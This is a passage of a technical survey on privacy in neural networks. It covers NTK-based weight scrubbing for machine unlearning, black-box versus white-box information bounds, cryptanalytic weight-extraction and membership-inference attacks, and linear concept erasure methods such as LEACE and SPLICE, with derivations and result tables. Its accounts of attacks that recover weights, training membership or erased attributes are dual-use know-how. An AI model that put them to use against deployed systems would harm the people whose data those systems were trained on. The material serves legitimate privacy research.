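| (0, 0.01) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 4.5 |

If all ordinary inputs are like the first row, changing the second weight does not affect their outputs. Directions in which the weights can change without affecting these outputs make up the null space of the weights. Networks with far more weights than training examples have a large null space, and the forget set may have influenced where in that space training ended. Someone who holds the weights can see this influence, but ordinary queries do not reveal it. Golatkar and colleagues often found that the scrubbed and retrained networks had very different weights but similar outputs.

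An attacker can send unusual inputs, however, and may find one whose output depends on the second weight. A query can reveal this weight even when the outputs are similar. In the last row of the table, the outputs differ by only 0.03, but the noise is smaller still, so this query is as revealing as the one with a gap of 3. The query in the row above it has a gap a hundred times as large but reveals almost nothing, because the noise from the first weight is much larger than the gap.

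Adding up the bounds for single queries can give a total that is too low. In the example, (1, 0) alone reveals nothing and (1, 1) alone has a bound of 2.25 nats. But an attacker who subtracts the first answer from the second gets the second weight, and the bound for the pair is 4.5 nats. The subtraction works because scrubbing adds noise to the weights only once, so all the answers share it. For the same reason, repeating a query reveals nothing new. The bound therefore has to be calculated for each list of queries as a whole. Once the answers together depend on every direction in the weights, the black-box bound in this example equals the white-box bound.

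The formula also assumes that the list of queries is fixed in advance, but a real attacker can choose each query after seeing the previous answer. The white-box bound covers that attacker too.

### Moving the weights with the neural tangent kernel

The new method first shifts the original weights most of the way toward the retrained weights, which leaves a smaller difference for the noise to mask. It calculates this shift using a linear approximation from research on the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which describes how very wide networks learn.

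The approximation starts from a network pretrained on other data, whose weights move only a little when it trains further on the data of interest. Near the pretrained weights w₀, each output is roughly a linear function of the weights:

f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + ∇f₀(x)(w − w₀),

where f₀(x) is the pretrained network's output and ∇f₀(x) is its sensitivity to each weight. For a linear model with more weights than training outputs and a squared-error loss, one can calculate where training ends. Many settings of the weights fit the labels exactly, and gradient descent from w₀ reaches the one closest to w₀.

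The kernel, Θ, is a matrix with an entry for each pair of training outputs. Each entry is the product of the two outputs' sensitivities to a weight, summed over all weights. It measures how much training on one example changes the prediction for the other. The theory becomes exact as networks grow infinitely wide. Golatkar and colleagues apply it to networks of ordinary size and rely on pretraining to keep the weights in the region where the approximation holds.

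Subtracting the end point of training on all the data from the end point of training on the retain set gives the shift:

h(w) = w + P ∇f₀(D_f)ᵀ M V.

V is the change that the outputs on the forget set need. It equals the retrained linear model's predictions for the forgotten examples minus their labels:

V = f₀(D_f) − Y_f + Θ_rfᵀ Θ_rr⁻¹ (Y_r − f₀(D_r)).

Y_f and Y_r are the labels of the forgotten and retained examples, D_r is the retain set, and the subscripts on Θ pick out the blocks for the two sets. The matrix ∇f₀(D_f)ᵀ converts changes in those outputs into directions in the weights. The projection

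P = I − ∇f₀(D_r)ᵀ Θ_rr⁻¹ ∇f₀(D_r)

then removes whatever part of these directions would alter the outputs on the retain set. Finally,

M = (Θ_ff − Θ_rfᵀ Θ_rr⁻¹ Θ_rf)⁻¹

sets the size of the shift so that, in the linear model, the outputs on the forget set change by exactly V.

For example, let a linear model have two weights that start at (0, 0). The retained example has features (1, 0) and label 1, and the forgotten example has features (1, 1) and label 3. Training on both gives the weights (1, 2), and training on the retained example alone gives (1, 0). The retrained model predicts 1 for the forgotten example, so V is 1 − 3 = −2. P reduces the forgotten example's direction from (1, 1) to (0, 1), and M is 1. The shift is therefore (0, −2), which takes the weights from (1, 2) to (1, 0). (The paper prints f₀(D_f) − Y_f in V with its sign reversed. That version would take the weights to (1,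 6).)

The same example shows why a Newton step isn't enough. At (1, 2) the model already fits the retained example perfectly, so the gradient of the retained loss is zero and the step would leave the weights unchanged, with all their information about the forgotten label. The retained loss is also flat along the second weight, so its curvature matrix has no inverse. The NTK shift succeeds because it also uses the starting point, (0, 0), which determines where in the null space training ends.

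Real networks don't follow the linear model exactly. Golatkar and colleagues found that it predicted the direction of training well but underestimated how far ordinary training moved the weights, so they rescale the shift. They also change the weight decay, a penalty that normally pulls weights towards zero, so that it pulls them towards the pretrained weights. After the shift, they add Fisher noise to cover the remaining error.

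### The experiments

The experiments used only 500 training images, 100 from each of five classes of CIFAR-10 or Lacuna-10, and the forget set was 25 random images from one class. Golatkar and colleagues used two image networks: All-CNN, which consists of convolutional layers, and ResNet-18, which has 18 layers and skip connections. They pretrained both on related data, trained them on the 500 images until they made no training errors, and ran each experiment three times. A third dataset, TinyImageNet, gave similar results.

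The NTK method's errors on the forget, retain and test sets were close to those of the retrained network. Fisher noise alone could forget as much only by causing many more errors on the retain and test sets. Continued training on the retain set alone did not remove the information. The NTK method also had the best relearning time. As the weights moved along the calculated shift, the outputs on the forgotten images came steadily closer to those of the retrained network, while the outputs on retained images hardly changed.

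Another test was membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a network trained on a particular example. The attack used the entropy of the network's output probabilities, which is low when the network is confident. A classifier learned to separate retained images from test images by their entropy, then judged the 25 forgotten ones. It should label them as training images as often as it does for the retrained network. A higher rate means information remains, and a lower rate points to the Streisand effect, where forgotten images stand out. The NTK method's rate stayed within the retrained network's range. The attack still detected the forgotten images in the network with continued training, and Fisher noise sometimes produced the Streisand effect.

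This is weak evidence of forgetting. With 25 images, changing one guess moves the attack's success rate by four percentage points, so the test can't detect small leaks. The attacker also reduces each output to one number and applies the same rule to every image, even though some images are easier to classify than others whether or not the network trained on them.

Golatkar and colleagues varied the amount of noise and plotted both bounds against the test error. More noise lowered both bounds but raised the error. At the same test error, the black-box bound for one query was orders of magnitude below the white-box bound, partly because a query returns only a few numbers while the network has millions of weights. Many queries together could reveal far more than one. Querying the network with forgotten images revealed more about the forget set than querying it with retained or test images, so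 someone who already has a candidate photograph can learn more by submitting it than by submitting an unrelated one.

The method needs too much memory for large datasets. The kernel for the retain set has a row and a column for each class score of each retained image. With 475 retained images and five classes, it has 2,375 rows and 5.6 million entries. For all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, with ten classes, it would have 250 billion entries and take up about a terabyte. Golatkar and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not ready for production and suggest computing the projection step by step without storing it in full.

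### Why editing the outputs is not forgetting

A company could reduce black-box leakage without changing the weights, by adding noise to the outputs or deleting the score for one class. Golatkar and colleagues do not count this as forgetting, because the information is still in the network and is only hidden from outsiders. Their scrubbing method always changes the weights, and the black-box bound measures how much information remains visible from outside.

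The distinction does not matter for an attacker who can see only the network's outputs. It matters once the weights leave the company through a leak, a sale or an open release, because the new holder can then remove the edit or bypass it by training a new last layer on the hidden activations.

### Can unlimited queries replace the weights?

The black-box bound is useful when the attacker can send only a limited number of queries. With unlimited queries, an attacker might be able to work out the weights, though Golatkar and colleagues left open whether this is always possible. They compare the problem to the Kalman decomposition in control theory, which identifies the parts of a system that one can steer and observe from outside.

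Knowing all of a network's outputs does not determine every weight. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which replace negative results with zero. Swapping two units in the same layer, along with their connections, leaves the network's function unchanged. So does doubling all of a unit's incoming weights, including its constant term, and halving its outgoing ones. Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres (2021), in *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network*, give conditions under which such reordering and rescaling are the only ways to change the weights without changing the function. They point out that an attacker who recovers the weights may learn sensitive information about the training data. According to the survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), a similar result has been known since the 1990s for networks with tanh units, a smooth alternative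 to ReLU.

Some ReLU networks also have hidden symmetries, which are further ways to change the weights without affecting the output. *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) gives the example of two units in neighbouring layers that are never active at the same time, so the weight between them can change slightly without affecting the output. If no layer is narrower than the input, a sizeable set of weight settings has no hidden symmetries, but another sizeable set does. The paper's experiments with randomly initialised networks suggest that hidden symmetries become more common as networks get deeper and rarer as the layers and the input get wider together.

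For almost all weight settings in one family of small networks, Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, describe every other setting that computes the same function. They also show that some of the symmetries relating these settings keep certain quantities constant during idealised training in infinitely small steps, while others do not. A quantity that keeps its starting value whatever the data are cannot contain information about the forget set. Where no such quantity exists, the weights may hold traces of the forget set that no query can reveal.

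So far, researchers have demonstrated weight recovery in practice on small networks. In *Navigating the Deep*, Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) recovered almost all the weights of networks with eight hidden layers of eight units each. On 73% of the input space, the recovered copy's outputs were within 0.04% of the original's. Their attack assumes someone who knows the architecture, can submit any input and sees the raw outputs at 64-bit precision.

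Many services show only the predicted label. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) argues that the changes an attacker needs to observe can then become exponentially harder to find as networks get deeper, and proposes a partial workaround. Ito, Miura and Todo have since recovered networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 units from labels alone, in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026). The copies agreed with the originals on more than 98% of 100,000 random inputs. The attack missed only units that never or hardly ever become active.

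For some small networks, queries can recover nearly everything in the weights except the order and scale of the units. This isn't possible for every network. If a ReLU unit dies partway through training, meaning it no longer responds to any training input, its weights receive no further corrections from the data. They may still hold traces of earlier examples, which someone with access to the weights could see but someone sending queries could not. The demonstrations used networks with at most about 25,000 weights, so they don't show that such recovery is feasible for a large commercial model.

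### Do the weights help with membership inference?

An attacker may not need the weights at all if the outputs already contain everything useful about the training data. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, proved that this is so for membership inference under one assumption about training. They assume that training produces weights w with a probability proportional to

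exp(−total training loss / T),

where T sets how random the training is. Adding a record with loss ℓ(w) to the training data multiplies this by exp(−ℓ(w)/T) and leaves the other factors alone. For an attacker who knows the other training records, the log-odds that the record was in the training data are then

(τ − ℓ(w))/T + the log-odds before the attack,

where τ is a typical loss on this record for networks that did not train on it. The weights matter only through ℓ(w), which the attacker can calculate from the output and the correct label. For example, if T is 0.5, the typical loss is 1.2 and the observed loss is 0.2, an attacker who started from even odds should be 88% sure that the record was in the training data. An attacker who doesn't know the other records averages over the possibilities, and the weights still add nothing.

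Even a simple version of this test can work well. Sablayrolles and colleagues trained networks on half of ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million images, and guessed whether each image had been used in training by comparing its loss with a single threshold. For one large network, 90.4% of the guesses were correct. This fell to 68.0% when training also used randomly flipped and cropped copies of the images, which reduces memorisation.

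Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, object that stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, does not produce weights with this distribution. It takes steps of a fixed, often large size, whereas the 2019 assumption fits a method whose steps shrink towards zero. Suri et al. derive a different distribution by assuming that the loss is roughly quadratic near the end of training and that its curvature hardly changes when one record is left out. In their formula, the best guess also depends on the record's Newton step, which estimates how the record shifted the weights. An attacker needs the weights to calculate that step.

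Their attack also assumes that the attacker knows every other training record, and it performs much worse without this knowledge. That is a strong assumption for an ordinary attacker, but it fits the attacker Golatkar and colleagues consider, who knows the retain set and wants to learn about the forget set. To check that the advantage did not come only from knowing the other records, Suri and colleagues gave the same knowledge to an attack that uses only outputs. On a dataset of shopping records, their attack ranked a random training record above a random one from outside the training set 79% of the time, compared with 74% for the output-based attack.

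*ImpMIA* (Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, 2025) uses the weights in another way. In theory, after long training, some networks' weights are a weighted sum of gradients, one for each training example. The attacker has a pool of candidate images that includes the training set, and looks for the weighted sum of the candidates' gradients that best reproduces the network's weights. Images whose gradients have large coefficients are probably training images.

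The table compares these two attacks with LiRA, a leading output-based attack. LiRA trains many comparison networks, some with the record being tested and some without it, and checks which group the target network's loss on that record resembles. The figures are the share of training records each attack detects while wrongly flagging very few records that were not used in training.

| Study | Dataset and setting | False accusations allowed | Detected by LiRA (outputs) | Detected using the weights |
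|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suri and colleagues | Shopping records | 0.1% | 0.98% | 7.52% |
| Suri and colleagues | Handwritten digits, odd or even | 0.1% | 0.63% | 0.51% |
| Suri and colleagues | Clothing images | 0.1% | 0.63% | 0.89% |
| Golbari and colleagues | CINIC-10 images, training details known | 0.01% | 7.59% | 3.67% |
| Golbari and colleagues | CINIC-10 images, training details unknown | 0.01% | 2.27% | 5.32% |
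| Golbari and colleagues | CIFAR-10 images, training details unknown | 0.01% | 0.55% | 2.76% |

"Training details" here include the training settings, the source of the candidate images and the share of them that the network trained on. LiRA needs this information to build good comparison networks. Without it, an attacker who has the weights does better. Both weight-based attacks rely on marks that ordinary training leaves in the weights. Scrubbing disturbs these marks, so detection rates may differ for scrubbed networks.

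*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) still takes the older view that black-box attacks are nearly as effective as white-box ones, on the grounds that the best attack depends mainly on the loss. This is a fair description when the attacker can closely imitate the original training, but it doesn't hold in general. Suri and colleagues leave open how far the best possible attack with the weights would outperform the best possible attack without them.

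## Erasing a concept so that linear classifiers cannot find it

Concept erasure edits a network's activations to remove information about an attribute C, such as gender. Scrubbing the network's weights doesn't stop it from picking up C from new inputs. The simplest erasure methods prevent linear classifiers from predicting C; these classifiers use a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. This goal is weaker than zero mutual information between the activations and C, but it requires only means and covariances, and the best edit has an exact formula.

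### Removing one classifier at a time

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection in *Null It Out*. They train a linear classifier to predict C, then delete from every activation the component along the classifier's weights. That classifier now gives every input the same score. A new classifier can often still predict C from what remains, so they repeat the process until new classifiers do no better than guessing C's most common value.

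One round may not be enough. For example, suppose an activation has two numbers, x₁ = c + u and x₂ = u. The concept c is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and u is an independent random number with mean 0 and variance 1. The best linear classifier subtracts x₂ from x₁ and gets c exactly. Deleting the direction this classifier uses leaves (u + c/2, u + c/2), which still depends on c. If u is normally distributed, the sign of either number matches c 69% of the time. A second round deletes the remaining direction and leaves (0, 0), which removes u as well as c, even though u is independent of c.

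Ravfogel and colleagues tested the method on GloVe, a collection of word vectors, using male-biased and female-biased words. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling the two groups apart had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network could still do so with 85.0% accuracy.

Each round removes at least one dimension, and more if the concept has many values. In *LEACE* (2023), Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues tried to remove 18 parts of speech with this method from BERT, a language model with 768 numbers per activation. Twenty rounds removed 360 dimensions, but a linear classifier still did better than guessing. *Shielded Representations* (2023) points out that every projection also shortens the vectors, so enough rounds shrink them to zero.

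Most of these rounds were unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) removed only the direction between the average male-leaning and female-leaning word vectors. This single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds did, and it changed fewer of the similarities between other words.

### Why equal means are enough

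Belrose and colleagues proved why the averages matter. Let C be 0 or 1, with probability p of being 1. The following three statements are equivalent:

- **Linear guardedness:** for every convex loss, no linear predictor of C has a lower average loss than the best constant guess.
- **Equal class means:** the average activation is the same for C = 0 and C = 1.
- **Zero covariance:** every number in the activation has zero covariance with C.

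The last two are equivalent because of a short calculation:

Cov(X, C) = E[XC] − p E[X] = p(1 − p)(E[X | C = 1] − E[X | C = 0]).

Since p is neither 0 nor 1, the covariance is zero exactly when the two means are equal.

Equal means imply guardedness. A linear predictor's average prediction for a group is its prediction at the group's average activation, so two groups with the same average activation also have the same average prediction. With a convex loss, a group's average loss is never lower than the loss of its average prediction. Always guessing the shared average prediction therefore does at least as well as using the linear predictor.

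Finally, guardedness implies zero covariance. Take logistic regression, whose log loss is convex, and set all its weights to zero, so that it gives everyone the probability p. The slope of the average loss with respect to the weights is then

E[(p − C)X] = −Cov(X, C).

If the covariance is not zero, a small step against this slope lowers the loss, so the classifier beats the constant guess. Therefore, if no linear classifier can beat the constant guess, the covariance must be zero. For a concept with more than two values, the same argument works with a separate 0-or-1 variable for each value.

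### The smallest edit

An affine edit multiplies the activation by a matrix and adds a constant, Z = PX + b. It changes the covariance with C from Σ_XC to PΣ_XC, so it achieves linear guardedness exactly when P turns Σ_XC into zero. Many matrices do this, including one that deletes everything. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the choice that changes the activations least:

Z = X − W⁺ΠW(X − E[X]).

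Here W is a whitening matrix, which rescales the activations so that their components are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Π projects onto the directions that correlate with C after whitening, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. For a yes-or-no concept, with δ = Cov(X, C) and an invertible covariance matrix Σ of X, this simplifies to

Z = X − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(X − E[X])] / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ).

The numerator in brackets is, up to scale, the best linear prediction of C from X. LEACE therefore moves each activation parallel to the line between the two class means, by an amount that depends on how strongly the activation indicates one class.

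In the example with x₁ = c + u and x₂ = u, Σ has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and δ is (1, 0). The fraction equals x₁ − x₂, which is c. Subtracting it from x₁ gives Z = (u, u).

| Edit | Result | Mean squared change | Can a linear classifier still predict c? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nullspace projection, one round | (u + c/2, u + c/2) | 0.5 | Yes |
| Nullspace projection, two rounds | (0, 0) | 3 | No |
| Deleting x₁ | (0, u) | 2 | No |
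| LEACE | (u, u) | 1 | No |

Here, a projection along the difference in means deletes x₁. LEACE changes the activations half as much because it uses x₂ to restore the part of x₁ that is unrelated to the concept.

LEACE is the smallest edit however the components are weighted in the distance, because each component of Z can be found separately. It is the weighted sum of the original components that is closest to the original component, among those with no covariance with C. Giving one component more weight in the distance doesn't change which sum is closest. LEACE is the smallest only among affine edits that don't use the true value of C for each input. A small edit can still do harm, because the network may depend heavily on a direction in which activations vary little.

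Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on BERT activations for short biographies. After erasure, linear classifiers could predict gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The gap between genders in how often the classifier recognised a profession correctly fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the profession classifier to the edited activations raised its accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap again to 0.158. LEACE makes the average activations for men and women equal overall, which does not guarantee equal treatment within each profession.

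### What equal means leave behind

Suppose a number is normally distributed with mean 0 in two equally common groups, with a standard deviation of 1 in one group and 3 in the other. LEACE changes nothing because the means are equal. But a classifier that guesses the wider group when the number is more than 1.57 away from zero, and otherwise the narrower one, is right 88% of the time for the narrower group and 60% for the wider one, or 74% overall.

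Even a one-sided linear rule, guessing "wide group" whenever the number is above 1.57, is right 62% of the time. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem is about average convex loss and the share of wrong answers is not a convex loss. Logistic regression on these data would give everyone a probability of 50%, so a standard probe would not detect the remaining information.

Real activations also keep much of the concept after erasure. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025), a classifier recovered the attribute 88.0% of the time before LEACE and 84.5% after. Nonlinear erasers try to remove what remains, but they usually damage other information more.

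The next layer can make the remaining information available to a linear classifier again. In the example with two spreads, if one ReLU unit receives x and another receives −x, their outputs sum to the absolute value of x. This sum averages 0.80 in the narrow group and 2.39 in the wide one, and a linear classifier can use that difference to predict the group.

### Scrubbing every layer of a language model

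In amnesic probing, researchers erase a concept to find out whether a model uses it. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT at a time and measured how well the model could still fill in missing words. With LEACE, which removed only 17 dimensions, performance hardly changed when they edited layers before layer 8 and dropped most at layer 11. With nullspace projection, the largest drop was at layer 6, but that method deletes hundreds of dimensions, which may harm the model for reasons unrelated to part of speech.

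*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) supports this concern. In two of its three tests, deleting random directions hurt the model more than nullspace projection did, so the damage from nullspace projection was not evidence that the model needed the concept. LEACE and projection along the difference in means did not have this problem.

A concept erased at one layer can return in later layers. They can make leftover nonlinear information linear again, draw on the vectors of neighbouring words, or receive an unedited copy through a skip connection. Belrose and colleagues therefore apply LEACE at every layer, which they call concept scrubbing. They fit an eraser at the first layer, run the edited activations through that layer, fit the next eraser to the output, and repeat this through the last layer. The erasers must be fitted in sequence because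 each edit changes the means and covariances in later layers.

They tested this on seven language models from two families, LLaMA and Pythia. An automatic tagger labelled each word's part of speech. They used about four million tokens to fit the erasers and another four million to measure how well each model predicted text. One control deleted as many random directions as the concept takes up. Another used SAL (spectral attribute removal), an older method that also achieves linear guardedness but ignores correlations between components. The table shows the average loss in bits per byte of text, so lower is better. The last column shows the loss of a predictor that uses only how common each token is.

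| Model | No edit | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
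| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Belrose and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on linearly encoded parts of speech, and that using SAL alone would have exaggerated this reliance. LEACE may exaggerate it too. Three of the four scrubbed Pythia models do worse than a predictor that ignores context, which is more damage than losing grammatical information should cause. A likely explanation is that their layers receive activations unlike any that occurred in training. The random control doesn't rule this out, because a few random directions probably account for much less of the variation in the activations than the directions tied to part of speech do.

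Scrubbing also caused numerical problems in a few models. A LEACE edit can make some vectors longer, and in these models the lengths grew from layer to layer until the computation failed. Whenever an edit would increase the total variance, Belrose and colleagues blend it with an orthogonal projection, which never lengthens a vector. Both matrices turn Σ_XC into zero, so any blend of them does too, and the guarantee still holds.

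### Leaks through a later classifier

A company might erase gender from a hidden layer and then train a classifier on the result to predict professions. The classifier's predictions may still reveal gender, because processing can increase usable information. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, study whether this happens with log-linear models (logistic regression and its extension to several classes).

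If no linear rule predicts C well from the activations, the answers of a yes-or-no linear classifier don't predict C well either. The classifier compares a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold, so an attacker who sees only the answer learns only which side of the threshold the input fell on. Any guess about C based on that is itself a linear rule. The formal theorem covers simplified models that output just two probabilities, δ and 1 − δ, depending on the side of the threshold. If such models can extract less than ε of usable information about C from the activations, they can extract less than ε from the answers.

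LEACE does not guarantee this condition. In the example with two spreads, a classifier that answers "yes" above 1.57 does so for 30% of the wide group and 6% of the narrow one. Ravfogel and colleagues also prove a version in terms of accuracy. If the two groups are equally large and no linear rule beats guessing by more than ε, then the gap between the groups' shares of "yes" answers plus the gap between their shares of "no" answers is at most 4ε. In the example, the best linear rule beats guessing by 12 percentage points and each gap is 24 points, so their sum of 48 reaches this limit.

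Classifiers with more than two classes can leak much more. Suppose activations are pairs of numbers spread evenly over the four quadrants of a plane, and C is 1 when both numbers have the same sign. The class means are equal, so linear guardedness holds. But from the highest-scoring class of a four-class classifier with the weights (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1), an attacker can identify the quadrant, which determines C. This is possible because picking the highest of four linear scores is a nonlinear operation. In general, if straight boundaries divide the space into regions that each contain only one value of C, some classifier with enough classes reveals C almost completely.

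Ravfogel and colleagues tested binary and multiclass classifiers on BERT activations for biographies, after a method called RLACE had removed gender by training a projection against an adversary. The outputs of binary classifiers for 15 pairs of professions revealed little about gender. But when the researchers trained multiclass classifiers specifically to leak gender, four to eight classes were enough to recover it almost perfectly. These classes did not correspond to professions, so the test shows that someone who designs the later classifier can recover gender, not that an ordinary profession classifier would reveal it. The result also matters for language models because they choose among thousands of possible tokens.

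### Where the edit sits and who can bypass it

The simplest way to apply the edit is as an extra step between two layers while the network runs. *Null It Out* puts this step just before the last layer and retrains that layer on the edited activations. Someone who has the weights and the code can delete the step, and anyone who can see the activation just before it can read X directly. Users who can only send queries cannot switch it off, although the outputs may still leak the concept.

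A related technique called steering removes a concept's direction from the activations while a model generates text or images. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that this is the same as LEACE when the activations have mean zero and are whitened. It also derives an edit that switches one concept for another by reversing the covariance with the concept instead of setting it to zero. Someone who controls the code can remove these edits just as easily.

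A company can also fold the edit into the weights. If the next layer multiplies its input by a matrix A, applying the edit first gives A(PX + b) = (AP)X + Ab, so a layer with weights AP and an extra constant Ab does both steps. A person who downloads the model finds no separate step to delete, and AP no longer shows how the original layer used the erased direction. But X still appears just before this layer, so the person can attach a new classifier there or train a replacement layer. Folding the edit into the preceding layer would prevent X from appearing there, but earlier layers would still hold the information, and a skip connection could carry it past the edit.

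The recipient has the least information when it is given only exported vectors. A hospital might share activations of X-ray images instead of the images themselves, after erasing a sensitive attribute. The recipient gets the edited activations Z but not the originals X, and it cannot reverse the edit because the edit removes all variation along at least one direction. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the main remaining threat, which is that a recipient that knows the attribute for some of the patients, perhaps from its own records, can train any kind of classifier on their vectors and apply it to the others. The network is also often public, so anyone who obtains an original image can compute X again.

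### Errors in the estimated means

The guarantee holds exactly only for the data used to fit the eraser. New inputs have slightly different means, and their difference does not vanish completely. Suppose an activation has d numbers and the eraser was fitted to n examples, a share p of which have the attribute. After whitening, each component of the estimated mean difference has an error with variance of about 1/(np(1 − p)). LEACE removes the estimated direction, but the error in the other d − 1 directions remains. For an attribute with a strong linear signal, He and colleagues therefore estimate the squared distance between the true means after erasure as

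(d − 1) / (np(1 − p)).

With 768 numbers per activation and an eraser fitted to 10,000 examples, half of them with the attribute, the means are still about 0.55 standard deviations apart. The AUROC, a common measure of how much this gap reveals, is the probability that a classifier gives a random person with the attribute a higher score than a random person without it. Guessing gives 0.5. An attacker who knew the exact direction between the means would reach 0.65, or 0.55 if the eraser was fitted to 100,000 examples. A real attacker must estimate the direction and will do worse.

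He and colleagues measured this on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with four image models and 85 pairs of attributes. On the data used to fit LEACE, a linear probe scored exactly 0.5 every time. LEACE guarantees this score, so it is not evidence about new data. On new photographs, linear classifiers averaged between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the model, while small neural networks averaged between 0.863 and 0.903. The nonlinear information left by LEACE was therefore a much bigger problem than sampling error.

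Someone exporting a fixed set of vectors can avoid the sampling error by fitting the eraser to those same vectors, but this isn't possible for a network that keeps processing new inputs.

### Keeping what the task needs

LEACE minimises the change to the activations regardless of what the network uses them for. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, introduce SPLICE, which also keeps the covariance between the activations and a chosen task label the same. SPLICE makes the smallest affine edit that preserves this covariance and prevents linear classifiers from finding the concept.

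One experiment applied LEACE and SPLICE to the last layer of Llama models, using prompts about professions. The aim was to stop stereotypes from influencing the choice between "he" and "she" while keeping factual cues, such as the difference between "waiter" and "waitress". In Llama 2 7B, one extra point on a stereotype scale originally multiplied the odds of "he" by 3.59. This factor fell to 0.85 with LEACE and 0.79 with SPLICE, where 1 would mean no effect. The factor for factual cues fell from 15.7 to 12.1 with LEACE but rose to 24.3 with SPLICE, so the model's behaviour can evidently change even when a covariance is kept fixed.

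The advantage disappears if one retrains the last layer without regularisation. Holstege and colleagues prove that all edits that remove the same directions then lead to the same predictions, because the new layer can undo any other difference between them. SPLICE also sometimes fails in a network's middle layers, where it may distort the activations too much. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) gives a geometric reason why preserving one feature while removing another can require large distortions. If the cosine of the angle between the two directions is ρ, the edit must stretch some vectors by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), which is 2.3 for ρ = 0.9 and 7.1 for ρ = 0.99.

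Erasing some concepts removes the whole activation. A concept with k categories takes up at most k − 1 dimensions, but a concept can also be a long list of continuous numbers. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) treats an entire second vector as the concept to erase. In its example, the activation and the second vector have the same number of dimensions, and every direction of the activation has some covariance with the second vector. LEACE must then remove every direction, even those where the covariance is small.

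A different conflict arises when the concept is correlated with the task. A study by He and colleagues used 19,237 chest X-rays to detect collapsed lungs while hiding whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. About 88% of the images with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. Suppose a linear score averages 1 for collapsed lungs and 0 for healthy ones, whether or not there is a tube. The images with a tube then average 0.88 and the others 0.11. LEACE must make these averages equal, so it has to either destroy the score or make it differ between images with and without a tube that have the same diagnosis. He and colleagues prove that no edit can achieve linear guardedness both overall and within each diagnosis while preserving a linear signal for the task.

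Their alternative, TC-LEACE, removes the linear trace of the tube within each diagnosis, but the diagnosis itself still partly predicts whether a patient has a tube. It applies the same affine edit to every image, so it can be used on a new image without knowing the diagnosis. The table shows AUROC on new patients. In the attacks, the attacker knows the diagnosis and tries to tell which patients with the same diagnosis have a tube.

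| | No edit | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear detection of collapsed lung | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Linear attack on the tube | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Best attack on the tube | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

TC-LEACE recovers most of the lost accuracy and leaks about as much as LEACE, but neither stops nonlinear attackers. The linear attack is slightly stronger after TC-LEACE because of the images without a collapsed lung. Only about 100 of these images in the fitting data showed a tube, so the mean difference was estimated poorly. When He and colleagues instead fitted TC-LEACE to the released vectors, the linear attack dropped to about chance. On CelebA, where most pairs of attributes are only weakly related, the improvement over LEACE was not statistically significant across all pairs.

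He and colleagues also tested an eraser that looks up the true attribute of each input and subtracts the average difference between the groups. Belrose and colleagues had shown that such an edit changes the activations less than ordinary LEACE does. On the X-rays, this eraser made the leak worse. For one image model, a neural network's AUROC at detecting tubes within a diagnosis rose from 0.803 to 0.946. The data-processing inequality doesn't rule this out, because the eraser takes the attribute as an input and can add information about it to the vectors.

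## How much information can survive perfect erasure

LEACE stops linear classifiers from finding a concept C, but nonlinear classifiers may still find it. To stop every classifier, an eraser must make the edited activation Z independent of C, so that I(Z;C) = 0. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* studies how much information about the original activation X can survive, and measures this utility by I(Z;X). The paper builds on privacy research in *Principal Inertia Components and Applications* (Calmon, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2017). In an example from that research, someone shares film ratings to get recommendations but wants to hide their political preference.

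### Five assumptions and a bound

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues make five assumptions:

1. The eraser sees X but not C, so C can affect Z only through X.
2. X and Z can each take only finitely many values.
3. C can take only finitely many values.
4. No activation occurs in two groups, so X determines C.
5. There are more possible activations than values of C.

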